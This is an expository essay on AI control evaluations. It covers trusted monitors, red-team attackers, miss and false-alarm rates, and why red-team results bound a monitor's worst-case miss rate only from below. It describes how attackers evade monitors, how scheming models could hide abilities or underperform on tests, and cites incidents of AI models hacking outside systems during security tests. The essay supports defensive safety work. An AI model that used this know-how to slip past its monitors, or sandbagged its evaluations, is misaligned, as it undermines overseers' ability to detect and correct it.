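# Lower Bounds on Attack Sophistication in AI Control Evaluations

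## What an AI control evaluation measures

An AI control evaluation tests the safeguards around an AI model. Evaluators suppose that the model is trying to do harm without anyone noticing, and they measure how often it would succeed. Such tests are needed because companies give language models long stretches of work, such as writing software, with little supervision, and nobody has a reliable way of checking what goals a model is pursuing while it does that work. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out the approach in a paper in late 2023. Shlegeris (2023) announced the paper in *AI Control* as a study of safeguards that work even if copies of a model collude against them.

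A company has two models. The stronger one does the most useful work, but the company cannot verify that it has no harmful goals. Evaluators call it the untrusted model and assume, for the test, that it is trying to cause harm unnoticed. The weaker one, which the company judges safe enough to rely on, is the trusted monitor. It reads each piece of the untrusted model's work and scores how suspicious it is. Staff then read only some top percentage of the work, ranked by score, hoping that it includes the harmful actions. The talk *AI Control Needs Redteaming* presents this as the simplest arrangement of its kind.

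The monitor is usually weaker than the model it watches because it is trusted on the basis of its limited capability. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* names only one way, short of a research breakthrough, to confidently rule out that a model is plotting, which is to show that it isn't capable enough to plot. It gives GPT-4 as an example. The division between trusted and untrusted models is also less clear than the labels suggest. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* concedes that deciding which models count as trusted is "very methodologically messy", and doubts that the concept of a trusted model will be robust enough to use by the time control matters.

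There are too many transcripts for people to read them all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had done in tests, training and other runs. Anthropic was looking for more incidents like four in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. A first automated pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts, a little under 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. One person spending five minutes on each of those would have needed about 380 working years. An earlier and much narrower search had missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

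### Why the test assumes bad intentions

A control evaluation starts by assuming that the model is hostile because, according to Redwood Research, intentions are much harder to test than abilities. A model that behaves well might be doing so to look safe. In *AI Control*, Redwood Research expects trustworthiness to become harder to verify as models get better at recognising tests and reasoning about strategy. Developers also can't vet a model from its design alone. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers build an aircraft control system to a specification, whereas developers find out what an AI model can do only after training it.

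Whether a model could get harmful work past a particular monitor is a more manageable question, because evaluators can set the model that task, train it for the task and count the results. A model might underperform on purpose, which complicates the measurement considerably, but there are ways to work on that problem. Security departments already reason this way about people. A serious company assumes that a few employees may be working for someone else and limits the damage they can do, rather than trying to guarantee that there are none. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Shlegeris makes the same comparison with bank tellers, saying that some will be dishonest, so banks make it hard for any teller to steal.

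The pessimism also makes a successful result apply to less dangerous models. If a safeguard holds against a model that always looks for a chance to subvert it, knows exactly which safety measures are in place, reasons about them invisibly and coordinates perfectly with its copies, it will also hold against a model that is confused, unaware of the monitor or not hostile. Redwood Research likens this to the mathematician Claude Shannon's maxim that designers of a secure system should assume "the enemy knows the system".

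Redwood Research does not think most of the danger lies in situations where all of these assumptions hold, since the first models to cause serious trouble may be rather incompetent schemers. A test built for the worst case will also undervalue safeguards that work well against incompetent schemers. The same essay expresses less enthusiasm for the worst-case approach than a year earlier, and suggests that about half of control research should use it. That seems reasonable. The worst case is worth assuming because it makes a favourable result easier to interpret, even if the typical case is milder.

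Evaluators deliberately avoid one pessimistic assumption, that the model will produce a perfect attack every time. Some attack will beat any monitor, so an evaluation that assumed perfect attacks would always find that the safeguards fail. Evaluators can instead measure how often a given attacker can find such an attack and carry it out, and a developer can try to reduce that rate. In Redwood Research's original experiments, some of the harmful work got past every safeguard. The researchers counted how often this happened and used that share as a cautious estimate of the risk, rather than concluding that the safeguards were worthless.

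### Why someone has to play the attacker

Evaluators need attacks to count how many a monitor misses, but ordinary work supplies few, and those are probably the wrong kind. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that AI systems in recent incidents capably pursued goals their supervisors would have rejected, such as hacking other companies, but left plenty of evidence in logs and in their written reasoning. Catching such cases shows that a monitor can catch a model that barely hides its behavior. To measure how well the monitor catches careful attacks, a company has to have someone create them.

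The test attacker, which practitioners usually call the red team, stands in for the untrusted model during the evaluation. It may be people, a model, or both working together. Typically, people look for an attack strategy, often with AI help, and then train or instruct the untrusted model to follow it.

The rules favour the human attackers while they prepare. They may study the kind of work the model will face, test their ideas against the monitor repeatedly, and calculate how often the model should attack. They may not see the specific tasks used in the evaluation, so the model has to adapt the plan to each one by itself. A real untrusted model would have a harder time. According to Redwood Research, it can do less extended thinking out of sight, knows less about the safeguards, and gets hardly any practice, because a failed attempt may expose it.

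The test attacker has these advantages because it must be at least as good at finding attacks as the untrusted model would be. If it is, and it searches hard without finding a good attack, there is some reason to think the model wouldn't find one either. If the test attacker is less capable than the model, its failure may only reflect its own lack of skill. A successful attack, however, shows that the monitor can be beaten, regardless of who devised the attack.

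### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and the reviewers' day

The monitor scores each piece of work, and a person reviews any work whose score reaches a chosen threshold. Evaluators describe the effect of that threshold with two rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless work that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that it fails to flag. Both are needed because a monitor could avoid all misses by flagging everything, or all false alarms by flagging nothing. Accuracy is also a poor measure when attacks are rare. If one piece of work in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99 per cent accurate.

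The reviewers' time ties the two rates together. Say the untrusted model turns out 10,000 pieces of work a day and the company has enough reviewers to read 100. Nearly all the work is harmless, so nearly all the flagged work will be harmless too, and the false-alarm rate that the company can afford is roughly

reviews available ÷ pieces of work = 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1 per cent.

Real attacks take up a few of the reviews, but this hardly changes the figure. If ten of the day's pieces were attacks and the monitor flagged seven of them, the remaining 93 reviews would cover 0.93 per cent of the 9,990 harmless pieces.

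The evaluators run the monitor over a large sample of harmless work and set the threshold at the score that only 1 per cent of the sample exceeds. Then they run the monitor over the test attacker's attacks and count how many score at or below the threshold. If 60 of 200 attacks do, the miss rate is 30 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

A monitor's miss rate depends on the false-alarm rate at which it is measured. If the company has enough reviewers to read 500 pieces a day, it can accept a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The threshold drops, and perhaps only 20 of the same 200 attacks now fall below it, a miss rate of 10 per cent, even though the monitor and the attacks have not changed. (The counts of attacks are invented, but lowering the threshold can never increase the misses.) If the model's output instead grows to 50,000 pieces a day with the original number of reviewers,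 the acceptable false-alarm rate falls to 0.2 per cent, the threshold rises, and attacks that reviewers would previously have read get through. Two published miss rates are comparable only if they were measured at the same false-alarm rate.

How serious a 30 per cent miss rate is depends on how many separate acts the harm requires. Redwood Research counts it as a success for the safeguards when people catch a model in the act before it has done anything catastrophic, because the company using the model then knows it has a serious problem and has strong grounds to stop using it. If a harmful project takes five acts, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of going unflagged, the whole project escapes detection about once in 400 tries (0.3 to the fifth power is 0.0024). If one act is enough, the chance is 30 per cent. Independence is a generous assumption, because an attacker that has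 found a blind spot in the monitor can use it for all five acts.

A flag prevents harm only if the reviewer recognises what is wrong with the work before the damage is done. The miss rate measures only the monitor's performance, so an estimate of the total risk also needs figures for the reviewers' skill and speed.

### Three kinds of safety claim

Developers would use such a number inside a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments available to a developer with the help of a robber and a diamond. Why won't the robber steal the diamond? Perhaps the robber is an infant and cannot steal anything. For an AI model this is the inability claim: it could not do the harm even with no safeguards around it. Or the robber may be in jail. That corresponds to the control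 claim, on which the model could do the harm if left alone, but the safeguards would catch or stop it. Or the robber may be someone who does not steal, and then the developer is making a trustworthiness claim, that the model could do the harm and would not try. (Clymer and colleagues add deference, relying on the word of a credible AI adviser, for systems too complex for people to assess.)

Each claim requires different evidence. To support a claim of inability, a developer gives the model dangerous tasks, or safe stand-ins for them, and shows that it fails. A claim of trustworthiness requires evidence about what the model will do in untested circumstances, including some in which it may believe that nobody is watching. Control evaluations test the control claim. They don't measure whether the model is well-meaning, and a poor result is not evidence of bad intent.

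For some years, arguments that AI systems were safe relied mainly on the systems' inability to do dangerous things. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that the first safety cases would rest on inability, and that this argument would no longer hold once systems crossed the thresholds for dangerous abilities. Models were already nearing expert scores on some tests of those abilities. Transformer reports that on a biology benchmark released in July 2024, an OpenAI model had by September scored 75 per cent on correcting faulty laboratory instructions, while human experts with internet access scored about 79. In the same account, Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a shift from "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to the AI being unable to do them while people watch it very closely. Developers can still argue from inability and combine it with arguments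 about alignment and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this when it argues that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive hidden misalignment, and work under safeguards likely to limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

Control is more like inability than trustworthiness, because it also depends on something the model cannot do. The claim is that a specific model cannot get past a specific monitor, given a specific group of reviewers. If a more capable model replaces the original, the claim needs a new defence, even if the monitor has not changed.

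A control evaluation can be wrong even while the red team is still better at attacking than the model. If an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1 per cent, researchers at Redwood Research would guess that the real figure was more like 5 to 20 per cent, because the evaluation itself might have failed, for instance by missing attacks that nobody thought of. The red team's lead will also not last indefinitely. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) observes that a control argument needs the red team's strategies to be an upper bound on what the system could manage, and that this becomes difficult to justify once the system is comparable to human experts. Companies replace their models often and would like a monitoring arrangement to outlast the model for which they tested it, which raises the question of how much a test with today's attackers can show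 about future ones.

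## What a successful attack proves and what a failed one leaves open

A control evaluation measures how often a monitor misses the attacks that one red team devised. To judge the monitor against later models, a company would need the worst-case miss rate, V(s, M), which is the highest miss rate that any attacker of a given ability could reach. M is the monitor, together with the threshold that sets its false-alarm rate. s is attack sophistication, meaning how demanding an attack is to devise and carry out. It includes the attacker's skill, its knowledge of the safeguards, its access to tools and information, and the effort it can put in.

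Let A(s) be the set of all strategies that an attacker of sophistication s could devise and carry out, and let m(a, M) be the miss rate of strategy a against monitor M. Then

V(s, M) = the highest value of m(a, M) for any a in A(s).

Nobody can calculate V directly, because nobody can list every strategy in A(s). Researchers who study image classifiers have the same trouble with adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, designed to make the classifier err. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a classifier's true risk, its average loss when every image gets the worst permitted alteration, from the risk measured with one particular attacker. It calls the gap between the two the classifier's "obscurity" to that attacker. A classifier with high obscurity has many weaknesses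 that the attacker fails to find, so it can score as well as one with hardly any.

### What one attack establishes

Suppose a red team finds a strategy that gets 60 of 200 attacks past the monitor, a miss rate of 30 per cent. Ignoring sampling error, V(s, M) must be at least 30 per cent, because the strategy belongs to A(s) and V is the highest miss rate in that set. This holds even if the red team searched poorly or doesn't understand why the strategy works. As Uesato and colleagues note, any attacker gives a valid lower bound on the true risk.

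The successes have to be real. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) made 225 attempts to get harmful content out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, and an AI judge scored 40 per cent of them as successes. One of the researchers then read every response the judge had passed and found nothing usable for harm. The equivalent mistake in a control evaluation is to count sabotaged code as a successful attack when it would never have run. If 24 of the 60 missed attacks were like this, and all 140 of the caught ones were real, the miss rate would be 36 out of 176, or about 20 per cent, and the results would not support the claim that V is at least 30 per cent.

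The attack must also stay within the limits that s describes. Security researchers call such limits a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, hold attackers to the threat model that the defender has stated. An attack outside those limits may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the defender's claim, which never covered it. So if a red team needed three weeks with a private copy of the monitor to work out its strategy, the 30 per cent applies to attackers with that much time and access. It sets no bound for a model that gets one attempt and has never seen the monitor.

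### Which other attackers the bound covers

A lower bound found with one attacker also holds for stronger ones. Take a second attacker, of sophistication t, that can do everything the first can do and perhaps more. Every strategy in A(s) is then also in A(t). Adding strategies to a set cannot lower the highest miss rate in it, so

V(t, M) ≥ V(s, M) ≥ 30 per cent.

In other words, V never falls as s rises. If a test shows that a skilled programmer can get past a monitor 30 per cent of the time, it also shows that a model able to do whatever that programmer did could get past the monitor at least as often. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning from strong attackers down to weak ones: an attacker with less information about a system should not be able to do more damage than one with full information who tailors the attack to it.

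The proof holds only if the stronger attacker can copy the weaker one, and a more intelligent attacker may not be able to. In another experiment, Riegler and colleagues planted nine security flaws in a program and used a very small language model to look for them. The system found all nine when the model had hand-built tools around it, but the model alone could not trigger any of them. A more intelligent model without the tools might also do worse than the small model with them, so a bound measured with the tools would not cover it. For the same reason, attackers cannot all be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. A model may know more about software than a human red team but much less about the habits of the company's reviewers, in which case neither can copy everything the other does.

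Copying can also fail if the monitor knows which model wrote each piece of work. The monitor might reasonably ignore a clumsy error from a weak model, since weak models often make such errors, but flag the same error from a strong model, which would not be expected to make it. The stronger model would then be caught even though it copied the attack exactly. To apply the bound to later models, evaluators would have to hide the author's identity from the monitor or test how much knowing it changes the monitor's scores.

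The rule also doesn't predict how any particular model will perform. V describes the best attack available at a given level, and a more capable model may not think of it. Measured miss rates can therefore fall from one test attacker to the next while V stays the same or rises. Such a fall often indicates a fault in the test, so evaluators can use it as a check. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so if the red team does worse after seeing the monitor's instructions than before, its search for attacks is flawed. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check for image classifiers. When attacks that use detailed information about a classifier's workings do worse than attacks that don't, they take this as strong evidence that the classifier hinders one search method but still has its weaknesses.

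### What happens when the monitor changes

The lower bound applies only to the monitor that the red team attacked. If the company retrains that monitor or gives it new instructions, the old strategy may stop working, and V(s, M′) for the new monitor M′ could be lower or higher than 30 per cent. The evaluators can run the old attacks again, and the resulting miss rate will be a valid lower bound for the new monitor, but probably a poor one. Carlini and colleagues warn that researchers have adapted existing attacks to existing defences, so those attacks may well do badly or fail against a new defence that is no stronger. If the miss rate on the old attacks falls from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, the only reason may be that nobody has yet designed attacks for the new monitor.

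If the evaluators raise the threshold, V is still at least 30 per cent, because every attack that got through before will still get through. If they lower it, they have to count again, because the lower threshold may catch some of the 60 missed attacks.

An attack's success rate may also change with the type of task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a model which answers 60 per cent of the questions on a standard security test should do about as well on further questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from standard sets. Likewise, an attack strategy that beats the monitor 30 per cent of the time on short programming exercises might do better or worse in a large company codebase. The exercises still show that the monitor has a weakness, but they give less indication of how often it would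 matter in real work.

### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the red team works for a month and its best result is 4 per cent. This shows that V(s, M) is at least 4 per cent, but it sets no upper bound below 100 per cent, because there may be a better attack that the team did not try.

Security researchers have long known about this asymmetry. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observes that one failure can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. Herley mentions using a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't show that the password is safe, and it doesn't refute the claim that a thief will eventually guess it, because that could still happen.

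Just running a system for a long time is a particularly weak way to search for failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a failure, so the system would almost certainly look perfect. An attacker deliberately looking for that input might find it in an afternoon. But a red team can also search badly, and Carlini and colleagues remark that attacks very often fail because someone made a correctable mistake in applying them.

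A failed search is still some evidence that no attack exists, and how much depends on how likely the search was to find one. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the evaluation would have detected weaknesses if there had been any. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50 per cent probability that some attack of sophistication s beats the monitor more than 10 per cent of the time. If the red team had a 90 per cent chance of finding any such attack, its failure lowers that probability to about 9 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If it had only a 20 per cent chance, the probability falls to about 44 per cent (0.4 ÷ 0.9). Readers can't distinguish these two cases if they are told only that the red team found no attack above 10 per cent.

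### Whether a test can ever set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply this asymmetry to tests of AI models generally. They argue that when a model completes a task, evaluators know for certain that it can do at least that much, but when it fails they learn little, because they have no principled way to tell whether it could have done better. The model might succeed with better prompts, further training or new tools.

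In the main example, testers had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo try to exploit buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. In the first published test, the model exploited 5 per cent of them. Another group then put better software around the same model, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The original figure was a sound lower bound, but anyone who read it as an upper bound would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of twenty.

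Barnett and Thiergart add that models can learn during a task. A model that has part of every skill needed for something dangerous, or that narrowly fails at each part, may learn the rest from the material it is working with. By October 2026 it was well established that tests set only a lower bound on a model's capability, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this a commonplace. That paper proposes a further cause, which is that evaluators can certify only what they can perceive, so they will record two answers as one if they can't tell them apart.

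Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception, for the risk that people will misuse a model. If evaluators are better than any likely criminal at finding dangerous uses, and they find none, criminals probably won't either. Evaluators may have advantages such as access to versions of the model without safety training, or permission to train it specifically for dangerous tasks. The exception no longer holds if someone steals the model, because the thief then has the same tools as the evaluators. It is also more plausible for amateurs than for hostile states, whose full abilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important lines of attack, so they believe these evaluations don't qualify for the exception, although it is possible in principle.

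Let B be the highest miss rate that the test attacker achieved. The test shows that V(s, M) ≥ B. To conclude that V(s, M) ≤ B as well, the evaluators must assume, or show by other means, that no attacker of sophistication s could find a better attack than the test attacker found.

Whether a control evaluation can use this exception is open to dispute. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a control evaluation as misuse testing extended to a misaligned model. Instead of acting as a malicious user, the red team prompts or trains the model to attempt harm, or a harmless stand-in for it. On that description, the exception should still apply. Barnett and Thiergart think it does not. They argue that a human criminal has to draw the dangerous ability out of the model, just as evaluators do, but a model acting for itself does not, so it may use abilities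 that no evaluator has managed to draw out. It may also hide them during the test.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) takes an intermediate position. It lists the assumptions of any argument from control, one of which is that the red team is better at subverting the safeguards than the model is. The paper describes this assumption as plausible for now, but it identifies no reliable way to demonstrate it and expresses doubt that it can hold for sufficiently capable models. This position seems better than a flat "never". Barnett and Thiergart are right that the test cannot supply the upper bound by itself, but their own exception shows that a failed search can support one when there is independent reason to trust the searcher. The dispute is then about how good that reason is.

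A mathematical proof could in principle set an upper limit on V, which a search cannot. If someone proved that no attack of a certain kind beats the monitor more than 10 per cent of the time, V would be at most 10 per cent for attackers limited to that kind. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but noted in 2019 that such proofs generally covered only a specific set of examples and that verifying even modestly sized networks often took too much computation. Proofs also need assumptions about what an attacker cannot do, as Herley points out, and they don't cover an attacker who does it anyway. It is hard even to state what should be proved about a monitor that is itself a large language model reading ordinary text and code.

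### Bounds on the attacker and bounds on the monitor

The words "upper" and "lower" cause confusion because people apply them to different quantities. If V is the worst-case miss rate, a natural measure of the monitor's reliability is 1 − V, the share of attacks it catches in the worst case. Because reliability falls as V rises, a lower bound on what the attacker can achieve is an upper bound on the monitor's reliability.

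| Finding | Worst-case miss rate | Worst-case catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy gets past the monitor 30% of the time | at least 30% | at most 70% |
| A long search never does better than 4% | at least 4% | at most 96% |
| A proof that no strategy exceeds 10% | at most 10% | at least 90% |

The second line is the easiest to misread. If a monitor caught 96 per cent of the red team's best attacks, the finding shows that it would catch at most 96 per cent of the strongest possible attacks, not at least 96 per cent.

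The same measurement can be an upper bound on one quantity and a lower bound on another. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* explains this for tests by fully informed attackers. The robustness measured in these tests is an upper bound on worst-case robustness, because the attackers may have missed some attacks. It is also a conservative lower bound on robustness against attackers who know less. The paper presents the second bound as one that should hold, but it can fail if the informed attackers search poorly.

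*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses "upper bound" more loosely, to mean the most that an AI agent can do with good support. It recommends that people step in when an agent gets stuck on an irrelevant obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA. An evaluation result can fall short of the agent's maximum but can't exceed it, so in the stricter usage every result is a lower bound. Riegler and colleagues propose that developers label their capability results as lower bounds and publish the conditions under which they obtained them. For a control evaluation, those conditions would include the red team's tools, time and knowledge of the monitor. Unless they are published, nobody can tell which s the result belongs to.

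### Combining attacks case by case

Red teams usually find several strategies, and how evaluators combine the results can change the lower bound a lot. Suppose the untrusted model could attack on any of ten tasks, and the monitor misses attack A only on tasks 1 to 5 and attack B only on tasks 6 to 10.

| | Cases 1–5 | Cases 6–10 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | missed | caught | 50% |
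| Attack B | caught | missed | 50% |
| Better attack for each case | missed | missed | 100% |

Suppose attack A escapes detection only on the first five of ten cases, and attack B only on the other five. An evaluator who reports the most successful attack will report a success rate of 50 per cent, but an attacker who uses A on the first five cases and B on the rest will never be caught. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, made this point about image classifiers, using an example with two images and two attacks. The usual practice was to average each attack's results over the images and then take the highest average. Goodfellow proposed taking the highest result for each image first and then averaging, which never gives a lower figure and often gives a higher one.

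The difference can be very large. Suppose there are n attacks and n cases, and each attack works on only one case, different for each attack. Each attack then has a miss rate of 1/n, but the combined rate is 100 per cent. With a hundred attacks, the individual rates are only 1 per cent. A long table of attacks with low miss rates can therefore look like proof of a strong monitor, even if an attacker who picks the right attack for each case can beat it every time.

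To get the full benefit of having many attacks, the attacker has to know which one to use on each case. Goodfellow assumes it can try many attacks on one case and keep the best, but lists circumstances in which it cannot. The system may respond randomly, so an attack that worked in rehearsal can fail when repeated. The attacker may have too little time, or the defender may punish experiments, for instance by closing an account that seems to be trying one attack after another. An attacker with its own copy of the defence can avoid the punishment by rehearsing in private.

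An untrusted model in deployment usually has no private copy of the monitor to test attacks on, and a failed attempt may expose the model. Its success therefore depends on how well it can predict what the monitor will miss. In the example, exactly one of the two attacks works in each case, so the monitor's miss rate equals the share of cases in which the model picks the right attack. If the model picks at random, the miss rate is 50 per cent on average, no better for the model than always using A. If it chooses based on the task and is right 80 per cent of the time, the miss rate rises to 80 per cent.

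The 100 per cent figure comes from choosing between A and B in each case after seeing the monitor's verdicts. It is a lower bound on V only for attackers who could have made the same choices beforehand. For other attackers, it is an upper bound on the success rate they could get by mixing A and B. Evaluators can fairly measure an attacker's actual rate by having it choose an attack for each new case before anyone sees the scores, then counting how many attacks the monitor misses. They should also report the upper bound. If it is 100 per cent and the attacker achieved 55, a later model could nearly double its success rate just by choosing better between the same two attacks.

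### Showing that a monitor fails and showing that a test was hard

A lower bound can show that a monitor is inadequate. If a company can accept a worst-case miss rate of 10 per cent and the red team demonstrates 30 per cent, the monitor has failed against attackers at least as capable as the red team. This conclusion holds even if the red team was weak, since better attackers who reached 60 per cent would only strengthen it. The remaining question is whether the company's current model is as capable as the red team. If the attack took a team of experts, the current model may be unable to mount it, and the result is then a warning about some future model.

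Used only in this way, lower bounds can only lead to more safeguards. Herley describes this effect in computer security, where a newly discovered attack can justify adding a safeguard but no observation can justify removing one. A company that recorded only successful attacks would keep adding to its monitoring and have no way to tell which parts had become unnecessary.

Evaluators also use lower bounds to argue that a test was hard enough for a pass to be informative. They try to show that the red team mounted attacks of at least sophistication s, and then report that the monitor caught them. *The HACMS program*, an account of a project to eliminate exploitable bugs by mathematical proof, describes a similar case in software testing. A tool called Csmith generates programs to test compilers, which turn source code into something a computer can run. Csmith had exposed 325 bugs in various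 compilers. One of the compilers, CompCert, came with a proof of correctness for much of its code. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found faults in parts of CompCert that lay outside the proof. It had found no errors that produced wrong code in CompCert's proved middle section, though it had found such errors in the middle section of every other compiler tested. This result would have meant very little if Csmith had never found a bug anywhere.

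This argument fails if the red team is weak. If the attackers were less skilled than the evaluators believed, the evaluators will credit the monitor with stopping attacks that nobody made. Even if the attacks were as sophisticated as claimed, a pass shows only that the monitor caught some attacks of sophistication s, whereas V(s, M) concerns the best of them. The monitor may also miss some simpler attacks. For example, it might catch an elaborate disguise because the code looks oddly complicated, but miss a plain one-line error. Anyone who wants to extend the result to more capable models has to show that the red team could produce hard attacks and that it searched widely enough to find the easy ones.

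## How to establish that the test attacker was strong enough

A 4 per cent miss rate on the red team's best attack is evidence that the monitor is effective only if the team searched well for attacks, so evaluators need separate evidence about the team, starting with the resources it had.

### The parts of sophistication

Attack sophistication has four main parts. Skill is how well the attacker solves problems, and if the attacker is a model, it depends partly on the model's tools. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the monitor, such as its instructions and its threshold. Access is what the attacker can use, for instance a private copy of the monitor or the monitor's verdicts on earlier attempts. Effort is the hours, attempts and computing the attacker uses.

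One attacker is at least as sophisticated as another if it equals or exceeds the other on all four. If one has more skill and the other puts in more effort, neither ranks above the other. Mathematicians call such an ordering a partial order.

Whether an expert with one hour is a stronger attacker than a novice with a thousand attempts depends on the monitor. If the monitor has a weakness that only someone who understands the monitor is likely to find, the expert might have an even chance of finding it within the hour, while the novice, with a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt, would find it about 1 per cent of the time. If the weakness instead has no pattern to it, and any attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of hitting it, the novice has an over 99 per cent chance of success, while an expert who fits ten attempts into the hour has a chance of about 5 per cent.

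Effort can make up for a lack of skill, though not at a fixed rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran seven models through simulated cyberattacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved results by up to 59 per cent, and the person running the model needed no particular expertise. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a developer who trains a model with a tenth of the computing power needs roughly 25 times as much at run time to compensate. The rate varies between tasks, and larger models get more out of each token on long, hard tasks. So a single score that combined skill and effort would not hold for every monitor.

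The value of repeated attempts also depends on what feedback the attacker gets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models resubmit answers to the same problem, and told them whether each answer was right in some runs but not in others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, resubmitting raised scores by 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the feedback made no significant difference. In a control evaluation, the equivalent feedback is the monitor's verdict, so a thousand attempts by an attacker who sees the verdicts may be a much harder test than a thousand by one who doesn't.

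### What the report has to state

The report should describe the attacker on all four counts, and give the version of the monitor and the false-alarm rate. For example, it might say: "Three security engineers spent 400 hours on the search, using a named model with its reasoning mode on and a limit of 50 million tokens per run. They had read the monitor's instructions and saw its verdicts, but not its scores. They tried 60 strategies and stopped because they ran out of time. The monitor missed 4 per cent of attacks that used the best strategy, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent."

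A reader can compare a later model with that description, but not with a bare result like "our red team achieved 4 per cent". The report should also say why the team stopped, because a team that ran out of time may have been about to find something better, and whether any of the model's runs hit a limit. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a restrictive test. Some organisations do this, but not consistently.

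Academic papers often leave out even basic facts. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit released in May and revised in September, examined 18,574 records of papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Where possible, it compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

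Only 18.4 per cent of the full texts gave the date of testing, so the auditors had to estimate most dates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. It seems well established that papers lag behind the best models, but the size of the lag is less certain. The findings about poor reporting don't depend on the estimated dates. Of the full texts on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, 21.2 per cent disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

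Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for such papers and point out that nobody knows which results would change with a newer model. A control evaluation has the same fault if it uses last year's model with reasoning switched off as the attacker and doesn't report this.

### Planting a weakness for the attacker to find

Even a skilled red team with plenty of time can make a mistake that ruins its search. Evaluators can check for this with a positive control, a case with a known weakness that a sound test ought to find. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces such a check for image classifiers that are claimed to resist small changes to an image.

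The early layers of such a classifier convert a picture into a list of features, and the last layer converts the features into a label. For each test picture, the researchers generated many altered versions, some with changes well within the permitted size and others with changes exactly at the limit. They kept the feature-producing layers unchanged and trained a new last layer to put the original and the mildly altered versions in one class and the versions at the limit in another. If the new layer separated the two groups perfectly, the modified classifier was certain to have a weakness within the permitted range. Otherwise, they skipped that picture.

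They then ran the original evaluation's attack on the modified classifier. Its test score was the share of pictures on which it succeeded, and it needed at least 0.95 to pass. They also gave an attacker that guessed at random about the same number of tries, to show how hard the planted weaknesses were to find. Because most of the classifier was unchanged, anything in it that had obstructed the attack before would probably do so again.

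Zimmermann and colleagues applied the check to the evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of the 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For one of the two, the original attack had found the planted weakness in only 4 per cent of cases. After they corrected a fault in the evaluation code and let the attack search for longer, it found the weakness every time. The defence's reported accuracy under attack then fell from about 60 per cent to 1 per cent or less.

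Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the original testers had run it with the wrong target, an error that could not show up in the modified problem. In the other, the planted weaknesses were so easy to find that random guessing found more than three-quarters of them. Planted weaknesses can also be too hard for a good attack to find. The researchers therefore advise starting with the hardest version of the problem and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If random guessing does almost as well on that version, the attack is probably weak. If the attack does not get a near-perfect score on any version, it has failed the test.

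Four of the later attacks that broke defences also scored below the pass mark. So a successful attack still counts when the control fails, but the failure suggests that a better attack might raise the lower bound. It mainly weakens the claim that the red team found little because there was little to find.

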